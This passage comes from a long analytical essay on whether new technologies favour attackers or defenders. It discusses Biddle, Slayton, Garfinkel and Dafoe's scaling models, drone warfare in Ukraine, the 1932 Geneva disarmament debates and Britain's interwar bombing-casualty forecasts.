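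Even where all four premises are roughly true, they describe two gradual changes. Knowledge grows as people use a technology, and control gets harder as more of them do. There may be a period in between when a government has learned something useful and can still act without too much expense or difficulty. Collingridge didn't think the dilemma made control hopeless, and he recommended choosing technologies that people can correct or abandon if they turn out badly.

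However, the third premise may be too optimistic about offense and defense. Engineers could learn from car crashes because crashes don't adapt to seat belts, but attackers adapt to defenses. Castles protected their owners well for centuries until armies had cannons that could knock down the walls, and a lord could not have predicted from long experience of castles when that would happen. A government can therefore wait, learn exactly how a technology has shifted the balance so far, and still be wrong about the next ten years.

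### The claim that the balance rarely changes

Some AI optimists make a very different argument, which entered the debate in 2023. They say the balance between offense and defense has hardly changed through several technological revolutions, so anyone who expects AI to upset it needs strong evidence.

Their main evidence is a chart of deaths in war as a share of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The share varies widely but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and bombers. They also point to cybersecurity, where hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over even though the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. US military spending on cybersecurity grew by about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, roughly in line with the economy and the internet's growing share of it. In biology, they note that the cost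 of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable rise in biological attacks.

They suggest that one reason for this stability is that nearly every attacker also has to defend something. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to keep other hackers and the police out of the hacker's own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier may therefore give no one a lasting advantage, because everyone who uses it to attack also becomes easier to attack.

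Critics reply that two data series, one on war deaths and one on cybersecurity, are too little evidence for such a broad claim. Anyone arguing that the balance rarely changes also has to explain the best-known apparent counterexamples, such as cannons against castles, or machine guns and barbed wire against infantry.

War deaths are a bad measure of the balance. The number depends on how hard it is to attack, but also on how often and how long countries fight and how many people die of hunger and disease. Leaders' responses to the balance can also hide a change in it. If attacking becomes easier, frightened neighbors may form alliances that prevent a war. Fearon finds that European wars became less frequent and less destructive in the century when offense was stronger, so someone judging the balance by the death rate would get the direction wrong.

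The spending figures have a similar weakness. A budget that grows 4 percent a year for 40 years becomes almost five times as large. If the military had to spend that much more to stay equally safe, attackers might have gained an advantage, or the military might just have had far more computers to protect. No one can tell which from defenders' spending without some measure of what attackers spent.

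Even if the balance between countries is stable, the harm one person can do could also have grown a lot. Someone with a modern rifle or a homemade bomb can kill far more people in a few minutes than someone with a sword could. This barely shows up in a chart dominated by wars between states, but it is what people who worry about engineered viruses have in mind. The lack of a catastrophic biological attack so far is only mildly reassuring. If the chance of one were 6 percent every year, there would still be nearly a 5 percent chance (0.94⁵⁰) of getting through 50 years without any. Fifty years without an attack make a risk much above 6 percent a year unlikely, but they can't rule out a risk of 2 or 3 percent, which would be terrible.

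The idea that attackers also have to defend is more persuasive for countries than for individuals who want to kill as many people as possible and don't mind dying. A government that releases a virus has its own population to protect, while such individuals have much less to defend.

Skeptics of defense-first strategies argue both that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes and that nobody can foresee how it will change, but these are different claims. If the balance stays about the same, it is easy to forecast, because predicting "no change" will nearly always be right. There is then little reason to sort technologies by which side they favor, because few of them will make much difference.

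If changes are common and nobody can foresee them, "no change" is a bad forecast, and past stability is no reason to relax about AI. A government would then have good reason to prepare for several outcomes and keep its decisions reversible, rather than commit heavily to one technology because it looks defensive.

Both claims could be partly true. In many cities, a forecaster who says every morning that there won't be a major earthquake will have an excellent record, but that record isn't a good argument against strong buildings. If large shifts in the balance between offense and defense are as rare and hard to foresee as major earthquakes, a forecaster could judge ordinary technologies very well and still miss a technology that causes such a shift.

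## The view that the answer depends on scale, skill and time

Some scholars agree with the skeptics that a technology doesn't inherently favor attackers or defenders, but think people can predict the conditions under which it will help each. On this view, a forecaster might reasonably predict that a new tool will help attackers while both sides use it a little and defenders once both use it heavily.

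### Skill on the battlefield

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that the same technological change can have opposite effects, depending on the doctrine and tactics armies follow in battle, which he calls "force employment". According to a 2005 review, also titled *Military Power*, he thinks force employment matters as much as the size of the armies and the sophistication of their technology.

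Suppose an old cannon kills 20 out of 100 soldiers who cross a field in a line, and 4 out of 100 who move between patches of cover in small groups. A new cannon kills 40 of the soldiers in a line, but only 5 of those who use cover. The new cannon doubles the losses of a badly trained attacker but adds only one death per 100 soldiers for a well-trained one. An engineer who knows exactly how far and fast it fires still can't tell whether it favors defense without knowing how well trained the attackers will be.

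Two battles in France fit this argument, because someone who looked only at the equipment would probably have misjudged both. Machine guns and artillery had kept the front almost still for more than three years when, in March 1918, German infantry using such tactics broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks, though the Germans also had more troops there. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans had, but gained only about seven miles, largely because the Germans had arranged their defenses in great depth.

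*Biddle* (2006), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, points out that Biddle allows for exceptions. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had such advanced technology that it would probably have beaten Iraq however the two sides fought.

Forecasting the balance this way requires judging both what weapons armies will have and how skillfully they will fight. Military exercises, which outsiders can sometimes watch, give some evidence of skill. But many weapons take ten years or more to develop, and an army can get much better or worse in that time.

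### Skill and complexity in computer networks

Policymakers widely assume that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. Scholars lean the same way but haven't reached a consensus, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that asking which side has the advantage only makes sense for a specific operation between specific opponents. She compares each side's gains minus its costs. The costs depend mainly on how complicated each side's goal is and how well its organization manages complicated technology.

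Attackers and defenders both search a computer system for flaws. A bigger system has more flaws, so the defender is less likely to find them all first. But defenders can check software for common errors before releasing it, keep scanning for flaws and install updates promptly. They also have full access to their own system, while attackers have only a few ways in. Slayton concludes that attackers seem to have an advantage mostly because their goals are simpler and many defenders are badly managed.

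Stealing a file is fairly simple, but sabotaging a machine is harder because the attacker has to understand both the machine and the computer that controls it. Engineers often pass on that knowledge in person without writing it down, so attackers may need spies on site, which is expensive and risky.

Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel used against the machines enriching uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. In her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017), she estimates that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it and Iran only tens of millions on defense. She also estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, so cost was probably not either side's main concern.

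Slayton calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it delayed the program by less than three months, but her figures are compatible with a more favorable verdict. If preventing a year of the program was worth $10 billion to the attackers, a two-month delay was worth about $1.7 billion, which may be several times what they spent. This estimate assumes that the value of a delay is proportional to its length, which is doubtful. Still, an attack can be worth making even if it costs ten times as much as the defense.

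Brandon Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, since Natanz was isolated and cheap to secure. He also thinks that databases of public breaches, along with war games, could help forecast how likely an attack is to succeed. Slayton replies that victims hide many breaches and that intruders rarely reveal their failed attempts. When she asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts a successful breach took, he said they didn't record this because it would distract the participants.

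Slayton is probably right about the data, but this also limits how useful her account is. Her estimates took a lot of work, came years after an unusually well-publicized attack, and are accurate only to the nearest factor of ten. A funder can use her reasoning to predict that sabotage will usually cost more than theft, but not whether a new tool will cut the cost of sabotage by a tenth or by half.

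She also points out that attackers and defenders need very similar skills, because one of the best ways to protect a system is to try to break into it. She thinks this helps governments, which can stay ready to attack by practicing defense. This overlap makes things harder for a funder who wants to help only defenders, because a course on protecting hospitals also teaches people much of what they need to attack them.

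### How the balance changes with scale

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides do more of the same thing. They use a contest success function, a formula that turns the attacker's investment (A) and the defender's investment (D) into the success the attacker can expect (S):

E[S] = F(A, D)

E[S] is the expected value of S, or its average over many attempts. Investment can be money, soldiers or hours of work, and success can be anything the attacker wants more of, such as captured territory.

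Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between offense and defense often changes with how much both sides spend. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat $1 million of defense, it won't necessarily need $6 million to beat $2 million. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go around it, so a wall along the entire border is worth far more than twice as much. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might well have done noticeably better if both countries had had twice the resources.

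In their model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its troops evenly, with D/N at each point. At most M soldiers can usefully fight at one point, because crowded troops get in each other's way and make an easy target. The attacker sends M soldiers to as many points as it can. To break through at a point, it needs more than B times as many soldiers as the defender has there. The number who get through is

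E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

where aᵢ is the number of soldiers the attacker sends to point i, and Σ means adding up the results for all N points.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the formula with ten points and a required ratio of 2 to 1. If M is 10,000 soldiers and the two armies are always the same size, it gives these results:

| Soldiers in each army | Defenders at each point | Points attacked | Attackers who get through |
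|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 2 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 0 |

While the armies are small, the attacker can put 10,000 soldiers against a thin line, and a bigger army lets it do so in more places. But the attacker can't usefully put more than 10,000 at any one point, while the number of defenders there keeps growing. Once there are 5,000 defenders at a point, they can stop an attack of that size. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that a 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues, which has several dozen parameters, produces the same pattern.

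Their historical example is the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies used disinformation to make the Germans guard many possible landing sites, then landed a much larger force than the Germans had at the actual ones. Sword Beach was already congested, so sending more soldiers there would have gained the Allies little. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans might have been able to defend every site they considered plausible.

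### Ten flaws in a computer system

Their second model covers zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. The system has N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of zero days the attacker can expect is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The expected number of zero days is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds five, the attacker can expect 5 × 5/10 = 2.5 zero days.

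A related calculation gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day. Suppose each side independently finds each of the ten flaws with probability p. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker has found it and the defender has missed it is p(1 − p). The chance that this is true of at least one flaw is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Zero days the attacker can expect | Chance that the attacker has at least one |
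|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 94% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 61% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 9% |

When flaws are hard to find, neither side finds many. As both sides get better at searching, they find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. When both find almost all the flaws, the attacker knows of almost none that the defender missed.

The cost ratio also falls and then rises as the defender finds more flaws. To find one zero day on average, an attacker has to spend 1.1 times as much as a defender who finds one of the ten flaws, 0.4 times as much as one who finds five, and 1.1 times as much as one who finds nine.

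Forecasting with this model requires knowing roughly what share of the flaws defenders already find. The attacker has a 61 percent chance of a zero day both when each side finds 10 percent of the flaws and when each finds 90 percent, but better tools for everyone help the attacker in the first case and the defender in the second. Two teams can estimate the share by searching the same software separately. If each finds 20 flaws and 4 are on both lists, there are probably about 100 in total, so each team has found about a fifth and better tools will help attackers for now. The estimated total will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws.

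Helping only the defender is simpler. In the formula, a larger D never gives the attacker more zero days, whatever A is.

### Which assumptions matter

Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to their assumptions, such as making each new flaw harder to find than the last, don't alter the basic mechanism. But some larger changes would remove defenders' later advantage or make it very hard to reach.

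The simple model assumes a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that very effective tools would clearly favor defense in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. A company that rewrites its software every month could easily fail to do this.

The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, even if the attacker found it first. In practice, someone has to write a patch and millions of people may have to install it. Suppose defenders fix only half of the flaws they find before an attacker uses them. The chance that the attacker holds a usable flaw is then p(1 − p/2) for each one. This keeps rising until p = 1, so at that rate of patching, better searching never starts to favor defense. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has a 99.9 percent chance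 of holding at least one usable flaw out of the ten.

Ten flaws is also very few. With 1,000 flaws, an attacker can expect about ten zero days even when both sides find 99 percent, and is almost certain to have at least one. Slayton would expect this of a complex system. The condition that defenders find nearly everything is therefore much harder to meet for a national power company than for a simple app.

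On the other hand, the model overstates the attackers' advantage by assuming that the two sides search independently. If both use the same automated tool, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think the short-term effect of better tools is ambiguous, because automation helps attackers by letting each side find more flaws but may help defenders by increasing the overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that overlap is rare, so defenders' searches barely reduce the number of flaws attackers have. His argument fits the model when each side finds few of the flaws, but not when each finds most of them.

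### Cases where defense never catches up

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are together enough to produce an early advantage for offense and a later one for defense:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, but can succeed if it succeeds at one.

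They don't think missile attacks on a ship meet the second condition. If the ship divides its interceptors evenly among the incoming missiles, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q the chance that a surviving missile hits. Suppose P is 80 percent, every surviving missile hits, and the ship fires one interceptor at each. Ten missiles produce two hits, and a hundred produce 20. The ship can't build a wall of interceptors around itself because they would collide or destroy each other. More missiles on both sides therefore keep helping the attacker.

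Drones might be different, because they can hover and coordinate, and each one can stop several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms to help attackers at first. They call it "plausible but far from certain" that even larger swarms would help the defender.

In their follow-up essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) admit that people have often failed to forecast shifts in the balance, and have even missed shifts that had already happened. But they think some forecasts should be easier than others. When Britain built the first dreadnought, a new type of battleship, navies had to work out how to fight with it, and armed forces learn such tactics partly by trial and error. When Britain and Germany then raced to build more dreadnoughts, they were adding to an existing kind of force, and the effects of doing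 that should be more regular.

That argument is sensible, but they support it with models and don't give a record of such forecasts coming true. It also requires someone to recognize whether a change is only a matter of numbers, which can be hard, as it is with drones.

### What people predicted about drones

In 2020 Azerbaijan used armed drones extensively in its war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, and won. Many people thought this was the start of a revolution in warfare. A German military institute concluded that Germany's own forces "would have hardly stood a chance" against an opponent with such drones. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote that drones would change the nature of land power.

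*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli and colleagues (2022), identifies three common predictions about drones. The first was that drones would evade air defenses and so favor attackers. The second was that they would be cheap enough to make weak armed forces much stronger. The third was that they would make long-range strikes so easy that soldiers would no longer have to fight at close quarters.

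Calcara and colleagues disagreed with all three. They extended Biddle's argument to air warfare, where they think survival depends on avoiding detection while finding the enemy, and where skill depends more on technology than it does in ground warfare. They tested the predictions on Nagorno-Karabakh, the 2019–2020 war in western Libya, and the Syrian civil war, and found that air defenses and electronic jamming could stop drones. *Drone warfare*, an article on the website Defence Industry Europe, summarizes the evidence from these wars as showing that drones worked well only when skilled, well-equipped forces used them against much weaker opponents.

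Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) explain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* why drones are easier to detect than many people thought. Being small helps a drone only a little, because a radar's detection range depends on the fourth root of how strongly an object reflects. A drone that reflects a sixteenth as much as a plane can still be detected at half the distance. Operators can also change the filters that make radars ignore slow objects, and can put radars on masts, hills or aircraft to spot low-flying ones. They concluded that the drones of the time would not consistently get past a country's most modern air defenses, and they declined to assume that future drones would, since air defenses would improve too.

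But they looked only at drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff. They left out very small drones because their short range and light payload limit their effects to the tactical level "at most".

### What happened in Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By July, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) had cited the war in *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* as further evidence that large drones are vulnerable to air defenses. A year later, Biddle (2023) argued in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* that the war showed gradual change of a kind armies have always had to adapt to. In February 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) found that drones had given neither country a decisive edge, partly because each quickly copied the other's innovations, many of which used commercial parts.

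Small drones then became far more important. The Australian Army Research Centre puts the number at more than 200,000 a month in 2025, and reports that Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, an interview with the military analyst Rob Lee, attributes about 80 percent of casualties to drones.

That figure shows how soldiers get hurt, but not which side benefits. Accounts of the fighting are better evidence. *The Next Evolution in Ukraine's Drone Defense* (2026) reports that Ukraine used small drones to build a "drone wall", a deep defensive zone in which many Russian assaults ended with heavy casualties. Small drones therefore seem to have helped the defender at the front, the opposite of what most people had predicted for drones in general.

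*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Erik Davis, 2025) argues that large numbers of cheap drones challenge the traditional idea of concentrating forces. The invasion model can show why this might favor defense. Suppose drones make crowds of soldiers so vulnerable that M, the number who can usefully fight at one point, drops from 10,000 to 2,000. An attacker with 10,000 soldiers can now send 2,000 to each of five points, but 1,000 defenders at each point can stop them. The number who get through drops from 8,000 to zero, although neither army has changed size. These numbers are invented, but they show how a weapon that both sides have can help the side that doesn't need to gather its troops in the open.

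Long-range drones may have a different effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Iran's drones have recently caused problems for American and Gulf militaries. Long coasts and many cities are harder to cover than a trench line, so drones could help a country hold its border but make its power stations harder to protect.

The three predictions from before 2022 therefore had mixed success. Large drones did not make air defenses obsolete, and soldiers still fight and die on the ground. But the idea that drones would help weaker forces looks more plausible than Calcara and colleagues thought. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US government research center, says Ukraine has used drones to offset many of its disadvantages against a larger army. Calcara and colleagues were right about the drones they studied, but they did not study the drones that turned out to matter most.

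This also complicates Garfinkel and Dafoe's claim that growth in numbers is easier to judge than a new kind of force. Armies had small drones before 2022, and much of what changed was how many they had. But the larger numbers led to new tactics and new units, so the change wasn't only in quantity. The early years of the war did little to test Garfinkel and Dafoe's prediction about swarms because, as CNAS noted in 2024, people piloted most of the drones individually and the drones weren't broadly networked.

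Any judgment about drones may also go out of date quickly. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* cites an estimate that each side takes about six weeks to learn from the other's latest technology. When one side learns to jam a drone's signals, the other finds a way around the jamming. Ukraine's commander in chief says Russia plans to have 165,000 people in its drone force by the end of 2026. In *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Tsiporah Fried (2025) doubts that aerial drones will stay dominant, because defenses against them are improving so fast.

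Experts still disagree about how much has changed. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the new technologies in Ukraine together amount to a revolution in military affairs, a structural change in how wars are fought. An article in War on the Rocks, whose authors say they are revising some of their earlier views, suggests that drones may look dominant because the armies facing them maneuver badly. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which some historians think dominated battlefields only because good infantry had disappeared.

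### Whether "it depends" can be wrong

If a technology can help either side depending on the conditions, a forecaster can explain away any result by blaming the conditions. Blagden reports a similar complaint from scholars who prefer to define the balance by technology alone. They say that adding factors such as geography, diplomacy and domestic politics turns the theory into a "kitchen-sink" of variables that no evidence could refute.

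The complaint is fair when someone names the conditions only after seeing the result. But each of these accounts does rule some things out:

- Biddle would be wrong if troops who spread out and use cover regularly suffered as much from new weapons as troops who don't. His exception for overwhelming technology is a loophole unless someone says beforehand how large a lead counts as overwhelming.
- Slayton would be wrong if attackers who knew little about industrial machinery could regularly, cheaply and precisely sabotage well-run plants. A few expensive successes would not refute her, because she says only that such attacks often cost more than the defense.
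- Garfinkel and Dafoe's model would be a poor guide to real software if attackers kept finding more and more zero days after defenders were finding and promptly fixing most flaws. If defenders were slow to patch, the same result would show only that the model didn't apply.
- Calcara and colleagues would be wrong if large drones of the kind they studied regularly got through the most modern air defenses.

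Skill is the easiest condition to adjust once the outcome is known, because people tend to judge an army's skill by whether it wins. The claim that bad maneuvering makes drones look dominant has this problem. To test it, someone would have to rate several armies from their exercises before they fight, then check whether the highly rated ones lose fewer soldiers and vehicles to similar numbers of drones.

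## Could experts agree which weapons favor defense?

In 1932 governments put almost exactly this question to their military experts at the World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, which about 60 countries attended. On April 22 the delegations agreed to look for kinds of weapon that every country could give up or hand over to international control. They told three commissions, for land, sea and air, to identify the weapons that were "most specifically offensive", most effective against national defense, or most threatening to civilians.

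The commissions' reports, which fill about 40 pages of the League of Nations' *Conference for the Reduction and Limitation of Armaments* (1932), contain very few answers.

### What the commissions did

The naval commission first argued about how to frame the question. Some delegates wanted to imagine a sudden invasion and ask which weapons would help the invader more than the victim. Others said that whether any weapon is offensive or defensive depends on whether the aggressor or the victim uses it. The commission eventually asked which weapons would be most likely to bring an attack to a quick success, and let each country decide whether "attack" meant a policy of aggression or any offensive operation. It recorded that it was "very difficult, if not impossible" to define a mainly offensive naval weapon on purely technical grounds.

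The naval delegates then tried to write a common text on each type of ship, failed, and published a series of national statements instead. The land commission had a committee of experts answer technical questionnaires about guns and tanks, but it also ended up listing groups of opinion. The main positions were:

| Weapon | Who called it offensive | Who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Italy and China; 17 others, including France and Germany, for the largest ones | Britain, the United States, Japan, Australia |
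| Aircraft carriers | Japan and 15 others | Britain, the United States, Australia; France, if they carried no bombers |
| Submarines | The United States, Brazil, the Soviet Union; eight others for large ones | France, Japan, Poland and others; Britain, which called them only a threat to civilians |
| Tanks | Germany and many others | Britain, for tanks up to 20 tons; France, for tanks under 70 tons |
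| All military aircraft | Germany, the Soviet Union, China and four others | 22 delegations |

The air commission couldn't even distinguish bombers from other planes, because several countries used the same planes for bombing and scouting. Seven delegations suggested classifying planes by weight. They thought nearly every plane that weighed more than 1,500 or 1,600 kilograms empty was offensive and no plane under 600 kilograms was, but they admitted that no simple rule would classify the planes in between.

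### Interest and honest disagreement

National interest explains a lot of these answers. Britain, the United States and Japan had the three largest navies, and they judged battleships to be defensive. Germany's list of offensive weapons closely matched what the Treaty of Versailles had denied it after its defeat in 1918, including tanks, submarines, military aircraft and large battleships. If everyone had accepted the list, Germany's neighbors would have had to give up a great deal, while Germany had very little to lose.

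Several delegations also set the limit for offensive weapons just above their own equipment. The French said that only tanks of 70 tons or more were offensive, and the heaviest tank in the French army weighed about 69. The Soviet delegates put the limit for large warships at guns of more than 12 inches, and Soviet battleships had 12-inch guns. The British wanted to abolish tanks above 20 tons when their own main tank weighed less than 15, and they said openly that light tanks made up for their army's lack of men. Romania and Yugoslavia called their large Danube gunboats defensive, while Hungary called them offensive.

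The Soviet delegates complained that the experts were "only expressing the ideas and wishes of their respective delegations". The complaint had some merit, but it also applied to the Soviet experts.

But a country's interest in protecting its own weapons doesn't explain every vote. Japan had two of the largest aircraft carriers in the world and still classed carriers among the most offensive weapons. The United States had dozens of submarines and classed submarines the same way. Both answers may have been indirectly self-serving, since Japan worried about American carriers crossing the Pacific, and submarines threatened American battleships. A clever observer can find a self-interested motive for almost any answer, so the votes alone can't show who was sincere.

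The experts mostly agreed about the engineering, which is better evidence that their disagreement was honest. The land commission unanimously accepted that breaking the strongest forts, which have about two meters of concrete, takes guns of more than 320 millimeters, and that medium forts take about 250. The experts noted that an ordinary 155-millimeter shell goes only 45 centimeters into concrete. Yet the delegations that saw smaller guns as a threat to national defense disagreed over whether the threat begins at about 100, 155 or 220 millimeters. They disagreed partly because the threat depends on the defender's fortifications. A country with thick concrete on its border can ignore a gun that would wreck the defenses of a country with only trenches.

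Many of the other arguments had the same form:

- Austria and Hungary said that even small planes were offensive against them, because they had no air defenses and, in Hungary's case, a capital close to the frontier.
- Bolivia objected to any numerical limits for aircraft, since its planes took off from an average altitude of 4,000 meters.
- Italy and China said submarines were defensive as long as other countries had battleships, and would become offensive if battleships disappeared.

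These arguments are good regardless of what the delegates making them stood to gain. They also make a single worldwide list of offensive weapons nearly impossible to write.

The experts agreed most easily when they didn't have to decide whether a weapon was offensive. According to the League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932), a separate committee found unanimously that poison gas threatens civilians, because nobody can control it once it is released. The members disagreed about whether gas was also offensive, but they dropped the subject because the danger to civilians was reason enough to act. They condemned germ weapons as revolting, whether or not these weapons met any of the three tests.

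In June, President Herbert Hoover tried to settle the argument by proposing to abolish all tanks, bombers and large mobile guns. He wanted to make defense relatively stronger by weakening attack, which is the half of a defense-first strategy that slows offensive technology. The British refused to give up light tanks and also wanted to keep what critics called "police bombing", the use of aircraft to control remote parts of their empire. In July the conference resolved to limit the weight of tanks but didn't specify a maximum.

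The World Disarmament Conference adjourned for good in June 1934, after Germany had walked out. Better answers from the experts probably wouldn't have saved it. According to *France and the World Disarmament Conference of 1932-34* (Davies 2004), the main obstacles were political. France wanted guarantees against a German attack before it disarmed, and Britain and the United States wouldn't give them.

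### How countries used the weapons

The Second World War began seven years later, so some of the answers can now get a mark.

The delegations that called all tanks offensive said tanks would let an aggressor outflank the defenses and get deep into the country, and that the shock could cripple the defenders. That describes Germany's six-week defeat of France in 1940 fairly well. The British weight limit would have done nothing to stop it. More than half of the German tanks in that campaign weighed less than 10 tons, a class that supporters of a weight limit had described as scouting vehicles, and hardly any weighed more than 20. However, the limit would have outlawed one of the best French tanks, which weighed about 31 tons.

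The French delegates were partly right, though. They had said that tanks are as useful for counterattacks as for attacks, and that weight is a poor guide to whether a tank is an offensive weapon because defenders can use very heavy tanks to plug gaps in a line. Germany introduced its heaviest tanks from late 1942 and used them for much of the rest of the war to cover its retreats.

The American delegates said that a carrier's aircraft would be ineffective against a coast that had its own planes to protect it, but the Japanese delegates warned in 1932 that carriers were ideal for surprise attacks. In December 1941, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, which had plenty of planes, and destroyed many of them on the ground.

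The same Japanese delegates had said that international law removed any fear of submarines endangering civilians. The British had already answered this kind of argument by pointing out that a submarine has no room for the crew of a ship it sinks and is very vulnerable on the surface, so its captain will always be tempted to break the rules. They were right. German submarines later sank more than 2,500 merchant ships, many without warning, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Spain had suggested treating only submarines above 1,000 tons as offensive, which would have left out Germany's most common type, at less than 800 tons.

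Weight was no better a guide for aircraft. The Spitfire and the Hurricane, the fighters that defended Britain in 1940, each weighed about two metric tons empty. Both would have counted as offensive under the limit the seven delegations proposed.

The experts had worked out what size of gun would break a fort, but some attacks did not depend on artillery. In May 1940, about 80 German soldiers landed gliders on top of the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael and disabled most of its important guns with explosive charges.

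For nearly every weapon, somebody in Geneva gave a good answer, but a minister reading the reports in 1932 would have struggled to pick it out. Japan was right about carriers and wrong about submarines. Britain and the United States were right about submarines and wrong about carriers, the Americans badly so. Trusting the country with the most experience of a weapon wouldn't have worked either, since all three had plenty of experience with both.

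### One number for bombing deaths

British officials in the same period did agree about the effects of one weapon, but their forecast proved far too high. They expected sixty days of bombing to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

The method was a single multiplication:

casualties = tons of bombs × 50

Casualties here include both the dead and the injured, and officials assumed that about a third of them would die. The estimate of 1.8 million casualties implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day.

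Richard Titmuss, who wrote the official history of Britain's wartime social policy, traces the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs to a 1924 Air Staff calculation in the chapter *The Expected Consequences*. The staff looked at sixteen night raids on London in 1917 and 1918, which had killed 270 people and injured 818. It estimated that German planes had dropped 21 tons of bombs in these raids. The 1,088 casualties came to about 52 per ton, which the staff rounded to 50.

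Titmuss found several problems with this rate. The official history of the air war gives about 24.5 tons instead of 21. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush for a shelter caused another 28. Correcting for all three lowers the rate to 38 casualties per ton. Excluding a further 123 casualties from one disaster at a printing works would lower it to 33.

Even a perfect count would have given the officials very little evidence. Air raids killed only 1,413 people in Britain during the whole First World War, according to *Air Raid Casualties in the First World War* (2015), or 1,394 according to 1914-1918-online's *London, Bombing of*. The officials were extrapolating from 21 tons of bombs to 36,000, about 1,700 times as many. They also assumed that the last ton would hurt as many people as the first, although, as Titmuss points out, people would have left the city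 or moved to hospitals outside it by then.

The number spread anyway, and by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments were still multiplying by it without knowing where it had come from. The Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office worked out that coffins would take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials in lime instead. A group of leading psychiatrists predicted up to three psychiatric casualties for every physical one, which on the government's figures meant 3 to 4 million cases in six months. When the bombing came, psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted, according to The Spectator (1950).

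Early evidence from the Spanish Civil War made the forecast worse, though later evidence could have corrected it. According to reports from Barcelona, 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in March 1938, so the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its estimate to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after the department began using that figure, the Home Office received data covering 730 tons of bombs dropped on Barcelona over almost the whole war. The rate was 17.2 casualties per ton, within the range of 15 to 20 that large British cities later suffered. The Home Office had a nearly correct figure before the Second World War began, but Titmuss couldn't tell from the files whether the other departments ever saw it.

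*Arithmetic of Stress* gives a provisional estimate that Germany dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on the United Kingdom during the war. That is roughly twice the tonnage assumed in the sixty-day forecast, but the bombs killed a tenth as many people as predicted. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the bombs fell outside the big cities. Shelters and evacuation also saved lives, and officials provided both partly because the forecast had frightened them. But Titmuss thinks the gap also came from accepting old evidence uncritically and doing too little research on what bombs do.

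The officials had a reasonable excuse for guessing high, since their job was to prepare for the worst. But an exaggerated forecast of deaths is also a strong argument for giving a dictator what he wants. Titmuss quotes Winston Churchill's recollection that ministers had to imagine frightful ruin and slaughter in London if they quarrelled with the German dictator.

### What radar changed

Radar is a good explanation of why bombers didn't always get through by day, but it explains much less of the error in the casualty forecast.

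Stanley Baldwin's 1932 remark about bombers was fairly accurate at the time. One of the RAF's light bombers could outrun its main fighters. If the first reliable warning came when raiders crossed the coast 60 miles from London, a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour would reach the city 18 minutes later. Fighters could hardly take off, climb and find it in that time, and no air force could keep enough of them in the air all day.

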